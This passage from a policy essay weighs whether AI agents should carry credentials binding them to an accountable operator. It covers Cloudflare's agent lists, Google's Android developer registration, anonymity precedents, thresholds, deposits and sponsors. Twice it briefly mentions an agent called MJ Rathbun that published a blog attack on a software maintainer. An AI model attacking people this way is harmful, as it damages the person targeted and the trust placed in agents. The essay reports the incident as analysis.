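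Several of the critics have commercial interests. Montes built a payment service for agents, as Ingram points out, and Bright Data, which published *One Gatekeeper Is Too Many*, sells data collected from websites. Cloudflare has a commercial interest too, because it sells its own browser for agents and therefore judges applications from its competitors. There is little sign so far that it has abused this position, since two of those competitors were among the first four members. The risk is that it could do so later. Ingram recalls that Cloudflare once withdrew its services from Kiwi Farms, a forum known for harassment, and that its chief executive called the decision dangerous for an infrastructure company even as he made it.

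Cloudflare doesn't seem to have answered these critics by name. Its nearest reply is *Beyond IP lists* (October 2025), which proposes a common format for lists of agents' keys. Anybody could publish such a list, for instance of academic research agents, and a website could combine several. The post describes websites allowing everyone by default, then adjusting limits for particular operators. Cloudflare also promises to publish one of the first lists.

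An open format would let Jonas join a list that hobbyists maintain, but shops wouldn't have to use that list. A busy shop owner will probably keep Cloudflare's default setting. Cloudflare's influence comes mainly from that default, which an open format wouldn't change.

Cloudflare has since put more emphasis on conduct. PC Gamer's *'Increasingly the distinction between bots and humans is moot'* reports a 2026 post in which the company argued that visitors should be able to prove good behaviour without proving who they are, and said of agents and humans, "Both need anonymity." Cloudflare has also described moving from one-off checks to continuously assessing visitors' behaviour, including their cursor movements. Assessing behaviour would suit an operator with no documents. It would also make decisions harder to contest, because an operator can't easily see why software rejected its agent,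 as it could with a published list of entry requirements.

Payment networks and AI companies could exclude rivals more quietly. If shops admitted only agents that a large AI company had signed for, someone running a freely available model at home would have to rent an agent from one of those companies, however well their own agent worked.

### Android's developer registration

Google now runs the closest thing to a compulsory binding scheme for small software makers. In August 2025 it announced that Android phones would block normal installation of apps whose developers had not registered with Google, including apps from outside its own store. The rule covers "certified" devices, which ship with Google's services. These make up more than 95% of Android devices outside China by F-Droid's count, according to The Hacker News (2026).

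Google argues that when it removes a harmful app, an anonymous developer can quickly publish another. The same argument supports banning a root identity instead of a single agent. Google's *Android developer verification* adds that the company found over 90 times more malware from sources outside its store than inside it, but this figure doesn't measure how much malware identity checks would prevent. Keep Android Open, a campaign against the verification requirement, replies that malware developers can register too, and the trade in straw identities suggests that many would.

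F-Droid, a volunteer-run store for free and open-source apps, has the most to lose from Google's rule requiring developers' real names. According to heise's *F-Droid*, users can be confident that each app comes from the published source code and that nobody has tampered with it, so the developer's real name doesn't matter. F-Droid says it can't force volunteers to register, and that if it registered their apps itself, it would in effect seize the exclusive right to distribute them. It warned that the rule would end the project in its current form.

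F-Droid's method would be hard to apply to agents. Anyone can inspect the code of an open-source agent, but the same code may behave well or badly depending on its model, its instructions and what it reads.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, is more worried about the database. It gives the example of a developer whose app helps dissidents avoid surveillance, in a country where they could be prosecuted for distributing it. That developer would have to trust Google not to hand over their name. The EFF also mentions ICEBlock, an app for reporting US immigration officers' movements, which Apple removed at least partly because of threats from the US government. Google soon did the same. In February 2026 the EFF, F-Droid, the Tor Project and others published an open letter asking Google to drop the requirement for apps distributed outside its store, according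 to CADE's *Civil society groups oppose Google’s planned mandatory developer registration for Android*. TechRadar's *Proton, Tor, AdGuard among 40+ asking Google* puts the number of signatories at more than 40.

Google kept the requirement but made exceptions. Students and hobbyists can open a free account without showing government ID and share their apps with up to 50 devices, a limit Google raised from 20. They must still provide a payments profile with their legal name and address, according to Google's *Register for limited distribution on Android devices*. Companies can install unregistered apps on devices they manage, since their own administrators have vetted the software. Developers can also install anything on a phone they have connected to a computer.

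The largest exception lets users install unregistered apps. They must turn on developer mode, confirm that nobody is coaching them, restart the phone, wait a day and then confirm the change with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. They can leave the setting on indefinitely. The wait is meant to defeat scammers who keep a victim on the phone and rush them. Keep Android Open counts nine steps and calls the process a deterrent. Strangers can therefore install an unregistered developer's app, but few will bother.

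Google also narrowed the first stage. When the rules took effect on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, they covered only apps from participating stores (Keverenge, 2026, *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*). In January 2027 they will extend to every country, starting with seven distributors that include Google Play and Samsung's store, and over the following months they will reach every other source of apps, including F-Droid (Pogorelec, 2026, *Android developer verification will reach every install source*). F-Droid is still operating, and in September it announced a completely rewritten version (Mehta, 2026, *F-Droid's biggest update in a decade is coming despite Google's sideloading crackdown*).

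Google says that registered apps already make up over 99% of installs. This figure is a poor measure of how many developers the rule shuts out, because one popular app can have as many installs as a thousand obscure ones. It is also too early to know whether the rule has reduced malware.

### The case for unbound agents

In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax in Westerville, Ohio. Some carried her name and others were signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". Ohio fined her $100 under a law requiring such leaflets to name their author. In McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission (1995), the US Supreme Court struck down the law 7–2. The majority accepted that anonymity can hide fraud, but noted that Ohio had other laws against false statements and that authors may have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as fear of retaliation.

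A binding scheme could hide McIntyre's name from her neighbours and still record it with an issuer, but Watchtower v. Stratton (2002) suggests that this might not be enough. In that case, the Court struck down a village rule that made people register with the mayor's office before going door to door, partly because registration cost them their anonymity. A US law that required registration before an agent could post political arguments could be challenged under both precedents. Neither case restricts private websites, which can turn away unbound agents.

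Whistleblowers have more specific reasons to avoid a credential. A hospital clerk might use an agent to send a newspaper evidence of false billing. The agent could rewrite her account to disguise her style and answer the reporter's questions while she is at work. A credential that could be traced to her, even if only through two agencies and a court, would leave a record she had to worry about for years. She may also fear the authority that could order the trace.

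Some research works only if the subject doesn't know who is asking. *Global Shell Games* describes a study in which researchers posed as consultants and emailed thousands of company formation agents. If the emails had carried a university's credential, the recipients would surely have asked for more documents. People who look for security flaws may also need to hide their identities, since a website's owner could make the site behave properly only for known testers or threaten to sue them. Yet a site's staff need some way to tell a tester from an attacker. Cloudflare requires operators on its list of verified bots to give a contact method, and an address that reached the tester under a pseudonym would often be enough to sort out a misunderstanding.

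Other agents have no obvious principal. Suppose volunteers maintain an agent that sorts bug reports for an open-source project. Three of them hold its keys, and anyone can propose a change to its instructions. Binding the agent to one volunteer would make her answer for changes that others made. Even if the agent were bound to no one, the group could still be sued. An American court treated Ooki DAO, an online organisation that its token holders ran by voting, as an unincorporated association, and in 2023 entered a default judgment of more than $640,000 against it.

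### Does scale change the argument?

McIntyre had help from her son and a friend, and her leaflets could reach only a limited number of people. An operator with a thousand agents can write a different letter to every voter in a city. This matters even if nobody lies, because readers and officials judge an opinion's strength partly by how many people seem to hold it.

People were using fake identities to take part in public debates before AI agents existed. New York's attorney general found in 2021 that nearly 18 million of about 22 million public comments on US internet rules were fake. One college student had submitted 7.7 million of them under invented names. Analysts could spot many of the fake comments because they repeated the same wording, but agents would word each comment differently.

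This is a strong argument against unlimited anonymous agents, but it supports counting people, which doesn't require naming them. A comment site could give each verified person one pseudonym that works only there, and accept one comment from each. The student could have submitted only one comment among millions, and McIntyre would have kept her anonymity. She would still have needed an issuer to verify her, and anybody without accepted documents would have been unable to comment.

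Some harms also take only one agent, so they have little to do with scale. The agent MJ Rathbun published a single attack on one maintainer, and a limit of one agent per person would have allowed it.

### Binding only above a threshold

A service can let unbound agents take harmless actions and require a credential for riskier ones. Gmail does something similar with email. Since February 2024, it has applied stricter authentication rules to anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses. The rules identify a domain, not a person, but they put most of the work on high-volume senders, who are best able to do it.

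The US Supreme Court hinted at another kind of threshold in the Watchtower case, remarking that a rule limited to commercial activity and fundraising might have been better suited to preventing fraud. In the Chinese system that He and colleagues describe, each service can decide whether to demand proof, so an agent might read a timetable without a credential but need one to buy a ticket.

Monetary thresholds are easy to apply but also easy to get round. If a shop asks for a credential above €50, a thief with 1,000 unbound agents can place 1,000 orders of €49. Without binding, the shop can't tell that the orders come from one operator, so it can't add them up. Payment in advance would solve the shop's problem more simply. The price of an action is also a poor guide to the harm it can do, since MJ Rathbun's blog post, for example, cost nothing to publish.

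With a threshold, small operators pay nothing until they grow past it. The service absorbs the losses below the threshold and will presumably pass them on to its customers. Loosemore's controls on actions would reduce those losses without identifying anybody.

### Deposits, sponsors and limited access

Requiring a deposit for each agent avoids the disadvantage that identity checks create for small operators like Jonas. The cost of an identity check is mostly fixed, so operators with more agents pay less per agent, whereas the total deposit rises with the number of agents. Suppose a service asks for €100 per agent and the operator could otherwise earn 5% a year on the money. Jonas, with one agent, would give up €5 a year, while a spammer with 10,000 agents would have to deposit €1 million.

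An honest company with 10,000 agents would face the same demand, but the service could let it give its name instead. If binding cost €870 a year, as in Marta's case, deposits would be cheaper for an operator with up to 174 agents, and binding would be cheaper for one with more. Small operators would mostly choose to stay anonymous and large ones to identify themselves, and the service wouldn't have to decide who counted as small.

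A €100 deposit is too small to stop serious fraud, and a larger one would shut out poorer operators, who may have to borrow the money at interest rates far above 5%. A company that disliked a critic's agent could also file false claims against the agent's deposit. Deposits therefore seem to suit spam control and small purchases better than political speech.

A sponsor can answer for operators who lack both the documents and the money. Browserbase already vouches for its customers' agents to websites, and compares its signature to a passport. Organizations outside the AI industry could also act as sponsors. A university could vouch for a researcher, and NumFOCUS, the American charity that handles legal and financial matters for matplotlib, could vouch for an agent that matplotlib's volunteers maintained together. US securities law has a similar arrangement for whistleblowers, who can report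 anonymously and still claim a reward if a lawyer represents them. The lawyer knows the client's name, but the regulator need not learn it until it is time to pay the reward.

If a sponsor agrees to pay for harm, it has to charge at least

q × L + m

where q is the chance of a loss, L its size and m the cost of checking the operator. With a 1% chance of a €5,000 loss and €30 for checks, Jonas would pay €80 a year, much less than the €220 he would spend on his own credential. The sponsor bears the risk and in return decides whom to accept. It will tend to refuse people it can't assess cheaply, which may include those who needed a sponsor most.

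Sponsored operators that share a signing key can also be blocked for each other's misconduct. According to Cloudflare, Amazon plans to replace the single signing key in its browser service for agents with a separate key for each customer, so that a website could block one customer without blocking the others.

Limited access is the least burdensome arrangement for an operator. An unbound agent might read public pages at a modest rate, or submit a form that a person reviews. The website pays for the extra traffic and the reviewing, and the operator waits longer. If the limits are too tight, operators will stop declaring their agents.

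### When a voluntary credential becomes compulsory

Nearly all the schemes now in use are voluntary, but an operator's choice depends on what others demand. Let V be what an agent is worth to its operator each year, C the annual cost of binding, and s the share of that value that comes from services which insist on a credential. Binding pays when

s × V > C

If Marta's agents save €2 on each of 10,000 orders, V is €20,000, and her firm should bind them to an accountable principal as soon as services accounting for just over 4% of that value require it. Jonas's agent saves him €100 a year and binding costs €220, so he never binds it. As more shops require binding, he loses access to them and eventually switches the agent off.

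Demanding credentials becomes an easier decision for each shop as more honest agents are bound. While most are unbound, a shop that demands credentials turns away good customers. Once firms like Marta's have all signed up, it turns away many fraudsters but few honest customers besides people like Jonas, who spend little. Google is in this position with Android, where blocking unregistered apps affects less than 1% of installs.

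Most of the web is far from that point, judging by how rarely Arkose Labs found verified agents. Card payments could reach it much sooner because a few networks set the rules for everyone.

Websites went through a comparable change with encryption, which was optional until browsers began to label unencrypted sites "not secure". Chrome did this for all such sites in 2018. Small sites coped because Let's Encrypt issued certificates automatically and for free, which brought C in the formula almost to zero. A public or charitable issuer could do the same for people with agents, but a face check costs more than confirming that somebody controls a web address, and it still requires a document to compare the face with.

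Legislators can also limit the pressure directly. The EU's rules make its digital identity wallet voluntary and forbid services from disadvantaging people who decline it. A similar rule for agents would have helped Jonas keep his access, but not the hospital clerk, because the EU guarantees only that people can identify themselves in other existing ways.
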